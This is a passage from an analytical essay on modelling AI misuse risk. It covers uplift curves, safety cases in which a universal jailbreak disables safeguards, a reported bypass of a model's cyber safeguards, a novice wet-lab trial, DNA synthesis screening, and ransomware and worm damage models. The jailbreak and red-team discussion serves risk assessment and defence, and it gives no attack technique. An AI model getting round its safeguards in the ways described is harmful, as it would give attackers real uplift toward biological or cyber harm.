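| Actors make a fixed number of requests a day, and more would not help | Additional requests speed up the work | Too low |

The two-week minimum matters little in the invented example, where efforts shorter than that account for about 1% of the rate with the unprotected assistant. It could matter much more for a model that reduces months of work to days, because the attempts that model makes possible would not be included in a.

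Assuming a fixed number of attempts is harder to defend for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculated how AI changes the total number of attacks. They found the largest increases in scenarios such as phishing, where attackers are less skilled, but the number of attacks fell in one espionage scenario with highly capable attackers. Assuming that attempts are evenly spaced doesn't affect the yearly average.

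The average doesn't depend on independence either, since expected values add whether or not events are related. The safety case concerns expected harm, so a lack of independence doesn't invalidate it, though it does invalidate the Poisson formula for the annual probability. Shared jailbreaks do raise the average if they make E(r) smaller than the red team measured.

Assuming that AI changes only the time an attempt takes also means assuming that f(t) stays the same. But someone who makes visible progress with an assistant's help may keep going when they would otherwise have quit. If this raises the mean stopping time from three months to four in the invented example, the rate with safeguards rises from 0.15 to 0.21. Safeguards could also make people quit sooner for reasons other than the delay. The hypothetical company reports serious cases to the police, and a warning might frighten off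 a novice who had enough time to continue despite the delay.

Actors can also respond to safeguards by switching to another company's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between companies and types of harm, and that some can be broken quickly and cheaply. Other companies' models also make the baseline ambiguous. If p_none(t) includes help from those models, a company's uplift may be close to zero even when AI as a whole has raised the rate a lot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the risk Anthropic's systems add on top of other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

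Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for Q, the number of requests a day, to keep the estimate conservative. This is cautious in the red-team test, where a higher Q lets testers fulfil more requests before the company patches a jailbreak they have found. In the equation that shifts the curve, a cautious analyst would use a low Q instead. If the safeguards add time to every request, a higher Q means that a month of progress requires more requests and therefore more time spent on the safeguards, which lowers the estimated rate. In the variant where safeguards add half a day to each day of work, doubling Q while leaving p_pre(t) unchanged lowers the rate from 0.18 to 0.14.

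Other parts of the test overstate the risk. The testers are more skilled than novices on average, and they may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs the answers in a useful order. Whether this offsets the errors in the table is a matter of judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but warn that a very conservative one would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They also say this type of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests.

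### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Once a company releases a model, far more people search for jailbreaks than any red team has members. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working for everyone. They gave each attempt a random starting date and moved all actors to the unprotected curve on the day the jailbreak appeared. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold. The hypothetical company commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month, so it would have two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary.

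The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is public. Actors partway through an attempt continue from the chance of success they have already reached. The published pseudo-code appears to count their earlier progress twice, because it adds the progress made before the jailbreak to a later figure that already includes it. This would overstate the risk after the jailbreak, and removing the first term would correct it.

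The three-month delay depends on the shape of the success curve and on when the harm occurs. In the invented example, a universal jailbreak would eventually raise the rate from 0.15 to 0.25. The pseudo-code counts a success when the attempt ends, so the rate would reach 0.19 after one month and 0.22 after three. But if the harm occurs as soon as an actor succeeds, the rate jumps to 0.28 on the first day. It exceeds its final level because the curve is steepest at the start and all the actors who were still stuck on the safeguards begin to make progress at once. A company can count on months of warning only if success is very unlikely in the early months of an attempt.

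The month allowed for a response also starts only when the company identifies the problem, and identifying it can take much longer than a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected contractors and not the general public, so it may have added little risk, but it lasted eleven times as long as the assumed response. A red team attacking working classifiers would not have found it.

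Access to a model can also end within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all users and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company maintains that the bypass exposed only abilities that weaker models also had. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, says that the researchers had apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. In the safety case, the company restricts access when its estimate of risk gets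 too high, whereas here a government did so without any published estimate of the rate of harmful events.

Anthropic reported that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours and discoveries occur at random, we can be 95% confident that the average search takes at least 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Few novices working alone would search that long. But 1,000 members of the public who each spend an hour a day put in 1,000 hours daily, and once one of them publishes a jailbreak, nobody else has to search. An E(r) measured on separate testers before release can therefore be far too high afterwards. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working throughout deployment, with access to any jailbreaks other people have made available.

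### What companies publish instead

As of October 2026, no AI company or government institute appears to have published a risk estimate from this model, although companies may use something similar internally. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls the safety case one pathway among several and expects developers to adapt it.

Companies collect some of the same evidence but usually state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's framework mentions tests that identify "success per resources", which would be an effort-response curve. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the framework leaves an internal advisory group to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards meet a standard from its own policy. In its February 2026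 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August edition formalises the risk from misaligned AI systems but treats the risk from these weapons less formally.

A verbal rating avoids false precision, and some of the data needed to calculate a number don't exist. Any value for p_none(t) is a guess without a measured baseline of what motivated people could achieve with ordinary tools such as a web search, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely include one.

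Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier for each way of releasing a model, rather than a measure of time. The multiplier scales the harm that AI adds, and it is 1 when the public can use the model through a company's servers. It is lower for restricted access and may be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards. With their illustrative values for cyberattacks, the multiplier would have to fall to about 0.015 to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year.

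The invented example shows how demanding such a target is. If actors use AI only when it helps, the uplift falls to 1.5% of its level without safeguards when the safeguards delay actors by seven months, more than twice as long as the average attempt lasts. If attempts lasted a year on average, the delay would have to be 21 months. A single multiplier is easier to use than a delay, but it hides how much the effect of safeguards depends on how long actors persist.

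After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of individual jailbreaks in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score is the sum of ratings on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
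- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain it.

Most of this has a counterpart in the uplift model. Capability gain resembles the gap between p_pre and p_none, and the other three axes affect the time required, E(r). If the ratings were logarithms of these quantities, adding the ratings would amount to multiplying the quantities, as a rate calculation does. The baseline also works similarly. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that finds a software flaw called Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, much as a factor of zero would make a rate zero.

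The scale has no counterpart to a or f(t), and it doesn't refer to any period of time. Anthropic can raise a score at its discretion, for instance if no fix is available soon, but can't lower it. The company intends the ratings to help it decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, and it may not need to know the number of attackers for that. But the rate of harmful events depends on that number, so two jailbreaks with the same score could add very different numbers of events a year.

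## Laboratory skill and materials: what a measured bottleneck does to the rate

The values used so far for the bottleneck factor b have been invented. For biological attacks, much of b reflects laboratory skill, which written tests don't measure. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to make an experiment work.

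Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, investigated this with a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

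The five tasks used harmless materials and stood in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked, and the staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

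The sessions add up to 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Each percentage is therefore one point on an effort-response curve, and results may differ at other levels of effort. Half of the AI group had grown cells after 31 days, compared with 45 days for the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. With more time, this lead might have produced more completed sequences, or the same obstacles might have stopped people later.

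### From two percentages to a multiplier

The difference between the groups is −1.4 percentage points. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval of −8.8 to +6.1 points, and the paper's method, which works better with small counts, gives −9.9 to +6.9.

If nothing else changes, λ is multiplied by the ratio of the success rates with and without AI, which is 5.2/6.6, or 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. An event rate of 0.2 per year without AI could thus fall to 0.05 or rise to 0.52. The estimate rests on nine successes in total, too few to show that AI prevents attacks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

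They therefore also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It estimates that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and success at the whole core sequence by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). People who manage one task tend to manage the others as well, so the uplift for the three-task sequence can't be calculated by cubing the figure for one task, which would give 2.9. If everyone who could do the hardest task could also do the other two, the uplift for the sequence would equal the uplift for the hardest task.

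The 1.32 is probably a better input than 0.79 because it uses more of the data. However, the model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, and the results give some reason to doubt this, since success at growing cells was 1.25 times as common with AI and success at assembling DNA was 0.85 times as common. An analyst should at least enter the whole interval, which runs from a moderate reduction in the rate to more than a doubling.

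### Comparing the result with a 10-point threshold

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a threshold for concern of a 10-percentage-point gain in the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial. Both intervals for the trial's difference end below 10 points, so a gain that large looks unlikely on the trial's tasks.

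The comparison is imperfect for several reasons. The trial's participants had a working laboratory stocked with the right materials. They did simplified versions of the tasks and never had to combine them into one project. Real actors would face a harder job, but they might spend many more months on it. They would also use newer models, and perhaps use them better, because 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse.

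Whether the trial is reassuring about the threshold also depends on whether AI adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate or multiplies it, and one trial can't settle that. Righetti's model assumes that about 1% of these graduates could succeed without AI, so adding 10 points multiplies their success rate by 11. Adding 10 points to the internet group's 6.6% multiplies it by only 2.5. The trial doesn't rule out a ratio of 2.5, because the success rate without AI is uncertain. If it were 3%, for example, a 2.5-fold increase would add only 4.5 points. But if AI multiplies success by the same factor on harder tasks, even the trial's upper limit of 2.62 would raise Righetti's 1% to only 2.6%.

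As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of the 2025 trial would find. Their panel consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before the panel saw the 2025 results, its median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the panel predicted that 7% of novices using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The panel had just learned that it had been too optimistic about AI, so it may have overcorrected and made these later forecasts too low.

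### Steps in series

A participant had to pass every step in the core sequence, so the steps are bottlenecks in series. By the chain rule, the chance of passing three steps is s₁ × s₂ × s₃, where each s is the probability of passing that step given success at the earlier ones. If an AI system raised one step's probability from s to 1, the rate would be multiplied by at most 1/s. The increase would be smaller if the additional people who passed that step did worse at the remaining ones, as in the first invented example.

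The trial provides a three-step example. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. The published differences and ratios imply the following counts:

| Step | Internet group | AI group | Largest multiplier from perfecting the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 42 of 76 (55%) | 53 of 77 (69%) | 1.8 |
| Producing the virus, among those who grew cells | 9 of 42 (21%) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 4.7 |
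| Assembling DNA, among those who did both | 5 of 9 (56%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 1.8 |
| All three | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 15 |

The multipliers in the last column use the internet group's success rates. An AI tutor that taught everyone to grow cells would less than double the rate, however well it did in a test of that task. It could raise the rate more by helping with virus production, where most people who reached the step failed.

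The third row shows why s has to be conditional. Only nine of the 76 people in the internet group passed the other two tasks, and five of those nine also assembled the DNA correctly. Perfect help with assembly would therefore have added four successes, multiplying the rate by 1.8. Using the success rate for the whole group, 18% (14 of 76), would give a multiplier of 5.4. Multiplying the three overall success rates (55%, 18% and 12%) would also wrongly give 1.2% instead of the actual 6.6%, because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at the others.

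The AI group also lost its lead at this step. Fourteen of its members produced the virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA. With counts this small, the lost lead could be chance, but the chat records suggest a more specific reason. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but the models often made mistakes about DNA assembly. The AI group also asked for its first materials sooner, but it was no quicker to ask for the right ones.

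The 1/s limit holds only if the time AI saves on one step doesn't go into the others. A person who grows cells two weeks sooner can spend those weeks on virus production, and may succeed more often at it even without AI help on that step. An analyst with a success curve for each step could calculate this effect, but the trial doesn't yield separate curves because it let people work on several tasks in parallel.

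In that example, with p = 0.01 and b = 0.2, an AI system that removed every obstacle in b would raise λ at most fivefold, from 0.2 to 1 event per year, while one that perfected the steps in p could raise it up to a hundredfold. A step that AI doesn't affect, and that only one attempt in five passes, cuts the number of extra events to a fifth but doesn't change the ratio between the rates with and without AI.

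### Substitutes, and help with several steps at once

If an actor can try two independent routes through a step, with success probabilities q₁ and q₂, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), which is 75% when each probability is 50%. Raising one route's probability to 100% then multiplies the rate by only 1.33, because many of the people it helps would have passed by the other route. Closing one route cuts the rate by a third, whereas closing the only route would cut it to zero.

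Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which may explain part of the gap between the models' test scores and their effect in the laboratory. The internet group already had a good way to learn manual techniques, and uplift counts only what AI adds to that. A model could therefore score far higher than its user on questions about a technique and still contribute little if a video shows the technique better.

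AI can also help with several steps at once, and then the gains multiply. If three steps each succeed 20% of the time, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8%. Perfecting one step raises that chance to 4%, five times as much. Doubling each step's success rate to 40% raises it to 6.4%, eight times as much, though separate tests of the steps would each find a modest improvement. For this reason, Righetti's main scenario combines help in the laboratory with help in planning. In that scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

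### How much of the total risk depends on novices

A rise in laboratory success needn't raise the total risk by the same factor. Parry and colleagues asked their panel for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. They then asked again, supposing that a new trial had found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, although novices in the hypothetical trial were five times as likely to succeed with AI.

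The rate equation suggests a simple reason, which is that AI raises only part of the risk. Let w be the share of the current risk that comes from people whose success rises with AI, and r the factor by which their success rises. The total risk is then multiplied by 1 − w + w × r. With r = 5, the panel's answers imply that w is one third. The rest could come from sources that the uplift of novices doesn't affect, such as skilled attackers or accidents, which the question included. The panel also considered a trial in which 50% of participants succeeded. With r = 10 and w still at one third, the formula gives a risk of 1.2%, and the median forecast was 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and other explanations would also fit, but multiplying the whole 0.3% by r would give 1.5% for r = 5 and 3% for r = 10.

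In the first round, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that AI had made no significant difference in the trial, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. That is a small change given that the forecasters had overestimated success in the AI group fivefold, and it is consistent with novices accounting for a minority of the risk.

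### Access to materials

The trial did not cover acquiring materials, which is also part of b. The best-known defence at this step is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and what they want. The evidence on how much this would lower the rate comes mainly from forecasts and models.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. These are the median expert's forecasts:

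| Scenario | Annual probability | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 4.2 |
| The same, with mandatory screening and safeguards on AI models | 0.4% | 1.3 |

Probabilities this small are almost equal to event rates, so the two policies together multiply λ by 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. They remove about nine tenths of the increase due to AI. Under the first policy, the law requires DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Under the second, AI companies keep their models from public download and protect them against jailbreaks. Using 0.32 for screening alone would overstate its benefit. If the two policies reduced the rate by the same factor, each would multiply it by 0.57.

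These forecasts give an order of magnitude at best. Half of all non-experts being able to make influenza would require a far greater advance than an AI system doing well on a written test, yet the forecast risk is higher in the test scenario. Most participants expected that scenario after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that o3 had already reached that level in April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast were right, the risk for 2028 should since have been about 1.5%, but a different panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later still gave a median of 0.3%. Either forecasters are slow to apply their own conditional estimates, or they decided that the test was less informative than it had seemed, an explanation the laboratory trial supports.

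Screening enters the rate equation as the probability that an actor gets the material despite it. If 80% of providers screened and caught 90% of dangerous orders, and each actor placed one order with a provider chosen at random, that probability would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. The real value is higher if an actor can try again after a refusal, and lower if a refusal brings an investigation. Screening may also discourage people from trying, which lowers N rather than b.

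A DNA provider that doesn't screen orders is a substitute for one that does, so the benefit of screening isn't proportional to coverage. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a model of the choice between providers, which includes deterrence and repeated orders. In the model, going from 10% to 20% coverage reduces the risk very little, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 to 60%. IFP, a think tank that advocates mandatory screening, aims for more than 80%. It prefers DNA to other points of control because most other inputs matter for only some pathogens, and actors could switch to a different one. Those inputs therefore have substitutes in a way that made-to-order DNA mostly doesn't.

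### How far screening rules have gone

The survey's scenario requires the major economies to make screening compulsory, which they haven't yet done. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that executive orders from both Biden and Trump made US federal funding conditional on using providers that screen. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the government has since designed a workable system for federally funded science, but only Congress can extend it to other buyers. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening for those buyers is still "largely an honor system".

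A bill introduced in the Senate on 29 January 2026 would close this gap. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to make gene-synthesis providers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). California is considering a similar requirement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds rare bipartisan support for such rules but lists gridlock in Congress as one obstacle. The EU has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand has introduced legislation, and the UK government has called mandatory screening a priority.

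Even if the American and European proposals become law, they may not reach the coverage at which IFP expects a large benefit. By its count, the United States has 25% of the companies that make gene-length DNA and the EU has 11%, a total of 36%. China has 33%. Voluntary screening raises coverage, as do purchasing rules that affect foreign companies. At least one German provider adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. But the 0.4% forecast assumes laws that don't exist yet, so an analyst who includes the effect of screening in an estimate of the 2026 rate needs to use the coverage and detection rates of today's mostly voluntary system.

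## Cyberattacks: frequent extortion and rare worms

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check a forecast of their yearly rate against a count. Cyberattacks include both frequent and rare harms. Criminals extort money from companies so often that a tenfold error in the estimated rate should soon be noticeable. But a program that spreads by itself and destroys data worldwide may appear only once in a decade or two, so any estimate of its rate depends mostly on judgement.

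### Ransomware as a product of four factors

In a project led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. The attackers range from amateurs who redirect a company's invoice payments to leading states that spy on governments. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people attacks businesses with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The group also threatens to publish data it has stolen, and it seeks an average ransom of about $100,000.

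Each model multiplies the number of actors, the attacks per actor, the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability of success covers every stage of the attack, so the models have no separate bottleneck factor b.

To see how the factors combine in the ransomware scenario, suppose that ten groups each attack 200 small businesses a year, that 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and that each success does $0.8 million of damage:

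10 × 200 × 0.064 = 128 successful attacks per year

128 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year

The number of successes would vary by chance even if all these inputs were right. In a Poisson model, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its average, so an average of 128 successes has a standard deviation of about 11, or 9%. In nine years out of ten, there would be between about 110 and 147 successes. Yearly damage varies more than the count because some victims lose far more than others. If the standard deviation of the loss per victim is three times the average loss, the standard deviation of the yearly total is 28% of its average. Events that affect many attacks at once, such as the arrest of one group, increase the variation further.

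Errors in the inputs matter much more. If the 90% credible interval for each of the four factors runs from half the estimate to double it, and the errors are independent, the interval for expected damage runs from $26 million to $410 million.

Errors of this size are likely. Attackers publish little about their numbers and even less about their failures, and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. A phishing campaign can send thousands of e-mails, and each recipient who clicks on a link exposes a different target to attack. In their model of criminals who steal and sell passwords, Murray and colleagues count attacks on individual targets and set the probability that the campaign's preparations succeed to 100%. They reason that if the preparations fail, no attack takes place, so the failure reduces the number of attempts, not the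 probability that an attempt succeeds.

### How benchmark scores change the factors

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, mostly using data from the previous two or three years. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain problems from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the problems by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest one it could solve. Once experts have estimated the factors for several levels of difficulty, an analyst can look up the values for a new system's scores.

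No data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminals who would use the system, so these estimates rely on judgement. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on the small-business ransomware scenario, which has ten factors, counting each stage of the attack separately. Each expert had to estimate every factor at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates, and give a best guess, a range and a degree of confidence in the range for each. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

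The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with the difficulty of the test problem. This may partly reflect real uncertainty about more capable systems, but a simpler reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a quantity has no upper limit. If experts took account of disagreement, those with unusual answers would give wider ranges, but the average correlation between how unusual an answer was and the width of its range was only 0.38.

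For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. When they tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds such gaps. If the number of actors, the attacks per actor and the damage were all 70% lower, expected damage would be 37 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the overall increase in risk for the ransomware scenario were higher than the simulated experts', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

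### What the nine models found

With the AI systems of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in phishing by amateurs. It fell for espionage by leading states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but part of the fall seems to come from how the experts stated their uncertainty.

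For quantities, the models use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that, without AI, an attack most likely causes $0.5 million in damage but could cause anywhere from $0.1 million to $10 million. The expected damage is then $2 million. If a simulated expert's estimate with AI is $0.6 million, with a range of only $0.3 million to $1.2 million, the expected damage falls to $0.65 million even though the most likely damage has risen. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers expected damage in this way. Analysts should therefore check whether a change in expected damage comes from the most likely values or only from the ranges.

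No single factor accounted for most of the change across the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues measured each factor's contribution by the logarithm of its increase, because the factors multiply and their logarithms add. Suppose AI raises the number of actors by 50%, the attacks per actor by 10%, the probability of success by 100% and the damage per attack by 20%. Expected damage then roughly quadruples. The probability of success accounts for half of the increase, the number of actors for 29%, damage per attack for 13% and attacks per actor for 7%. In the actual models, the largest contributor differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attacks per actor. According to the simulated experts, attackers who launched more attacks would need more infrastructure and the police would be more likely to detect them.

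These results are out of date because they describe AI systems that could solve 55% of the problems in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The models also predict higher risk from a system that solves all the problems. Both estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the system and that defenders don't respond to it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

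### Checking a rate against ransom payments

Analysts can use records of a frequent harm to detect a bad model. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when yearly estimates of actual harm show no change. Analysts would know they had to review the model. A verbal prediction of "significantly" more damage would be much harder to prove wrong.

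Recorded ransom payments could provide such a check. If a quarter of the 128 victims in the ransomware example paid $100,000 each, criminals would receive 32 payments a year, worth $3.2 million. The records should be compared with this figure because the $102 million also includes losses such as interrupted business. If AI doubled the number of successful attacks and the same share of victims paid, there would be 32 more payments a year. That increase is almost six times the standard deviation of the original count, so one year of complete records would be enough to detect it.

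A match between payments and predictions wouldn't show that the individual factors were right, because 20 groups making 100 attacks each would produce the same total as 10 groups making 200 each. A mismatch can also have several causes. Average ransoms fluctuate widely from year to year, and some criminals have stopped encrypting files and now only threaten to publish them. Even so, payments can rule out badly wrong models, while data on a rare harm hardly test a model. If an event happens once every 26 years on average, the chance of five years without one is 83%, and it would still be 68% if AI doubled the rate.

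### Counting attacks instead of attackers

Analysts can avoid estimating the number of criminals by starting with the number of attacks. Anterola and colleagues take this approach to make AI companies' safety thresholds comparable. Google DeepMind defines its cyber risk threshold by the additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. Anterola and colleagues translate both into expected harm per year.

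In the ransomware example, a volume-based model would start from 2,000 attempts a year and reach the same 128 successes as the actor-based model. If the police shut down two of the ten groups, the actor-based model predicts 400 fewer attempts a year, unless the remaining groups expand. The volume-based model doesn't represent individual groups, so the analyst has to estimate the new volume separately.

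The same problem arises if AI increases the number of attacks, because newcomers would probably succeed less often than experienced criminals who work faster. Anterola and colleagues use the same probabilities for attackers of every skill level, so this difference doesn't appear in their results. An actor-based model can treat the groups separately, but only if someone can estimate each group's size.

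Starting from volume removes guesswork only if someone has counted attempts by the same definition the success rate uses. A security company's logs might record a thousand automatic probes by one criminal as a thousand attempts. The volumes in the thresholds paper are illustrative assumptions rather than counts.

Anterola and colleagues base the total harm on better evidence, an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and data on security spending. In 2024, the FBI received about 860,000 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, because a threshold based only on reported losses would greatly understate the harm.

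Fixing the total makes errors in the factors less important. An analyst who overestimates the number of attempts tenfold must underestimate the expected harm per attempt tenfold to reach the same $500 billion. The uplift then depends only on the total and the percentage changes. If AI raised both the number of attempts and the probability of success by 10%, harm would rise by 21%, or $105 billion a year, whatever the initial number of attempts. The remaining uncertainty about the total would give a range of $21 billion to $210 billion.

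This method doesn't work for attacks that nobody makes yet. As Murray and colleagues point out, if amateurs never attack a certain kind of target today, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are both zero. A percentage increase then can't describe the effect of AI, so the analyst has to estimate the new numbers from scratch.

### Worms: capability times willingness

A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate how much AI could increase the damage from worms that encrypt, corrupt or delete data. Individual hackers released many worms between 1998 and 2005, though most of these did not damage data. Better e-mail filters and faster security updates then made worms much harder to spread. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use contains only two major worms since 2009,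 WannaCry and NotPetya. Both appeared in 2017, within two months of a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion in damage and NotPetya roughly $10 billion.

They conclude that the main bottleneck is developing what they call elite exploits, programs that take control of widely used software without any action by the victim. The leak removed this bottleneck for two states at once, and both used the tools. This supports the conclusion and is also an example of a shared cause that makes events cluster.

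The model of worm risk divides attackers into five classes. For each class, Halstead and Righetti calculate the annual probability of an attack by multiplying the probability that its members can launch a major worm by the probability that at least one of them would want to. The probability of at least one attack in a year is then 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each class doesn't attack. Multiplying this by the damage per attack gives the expected damage from the year's first major worm. They leave out later worms because the first could inspire imitators or persuade companies to improve their security.

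The table shows the median estimates of willingness. The third column gives Halstead and Righetti's own figures, and the last two columns come from a survey of four cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters.

| Class of attacker | Estimated number | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyists | about 1 million | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
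| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States with strong cyber forces | 10 to 50 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | about 5 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The high values at the top partly reflect the size of the classes, because a million people very likely include someone who would release a worm. The largest disagreement concerns criminal groups and other teams of similar size. Halstead and Righetti think such groups would avoid the police attention a global worm brings, and they know of no case in which such a group released a worm to cause broad destruction. The superforecasters nevertheless put willingness at 90%.

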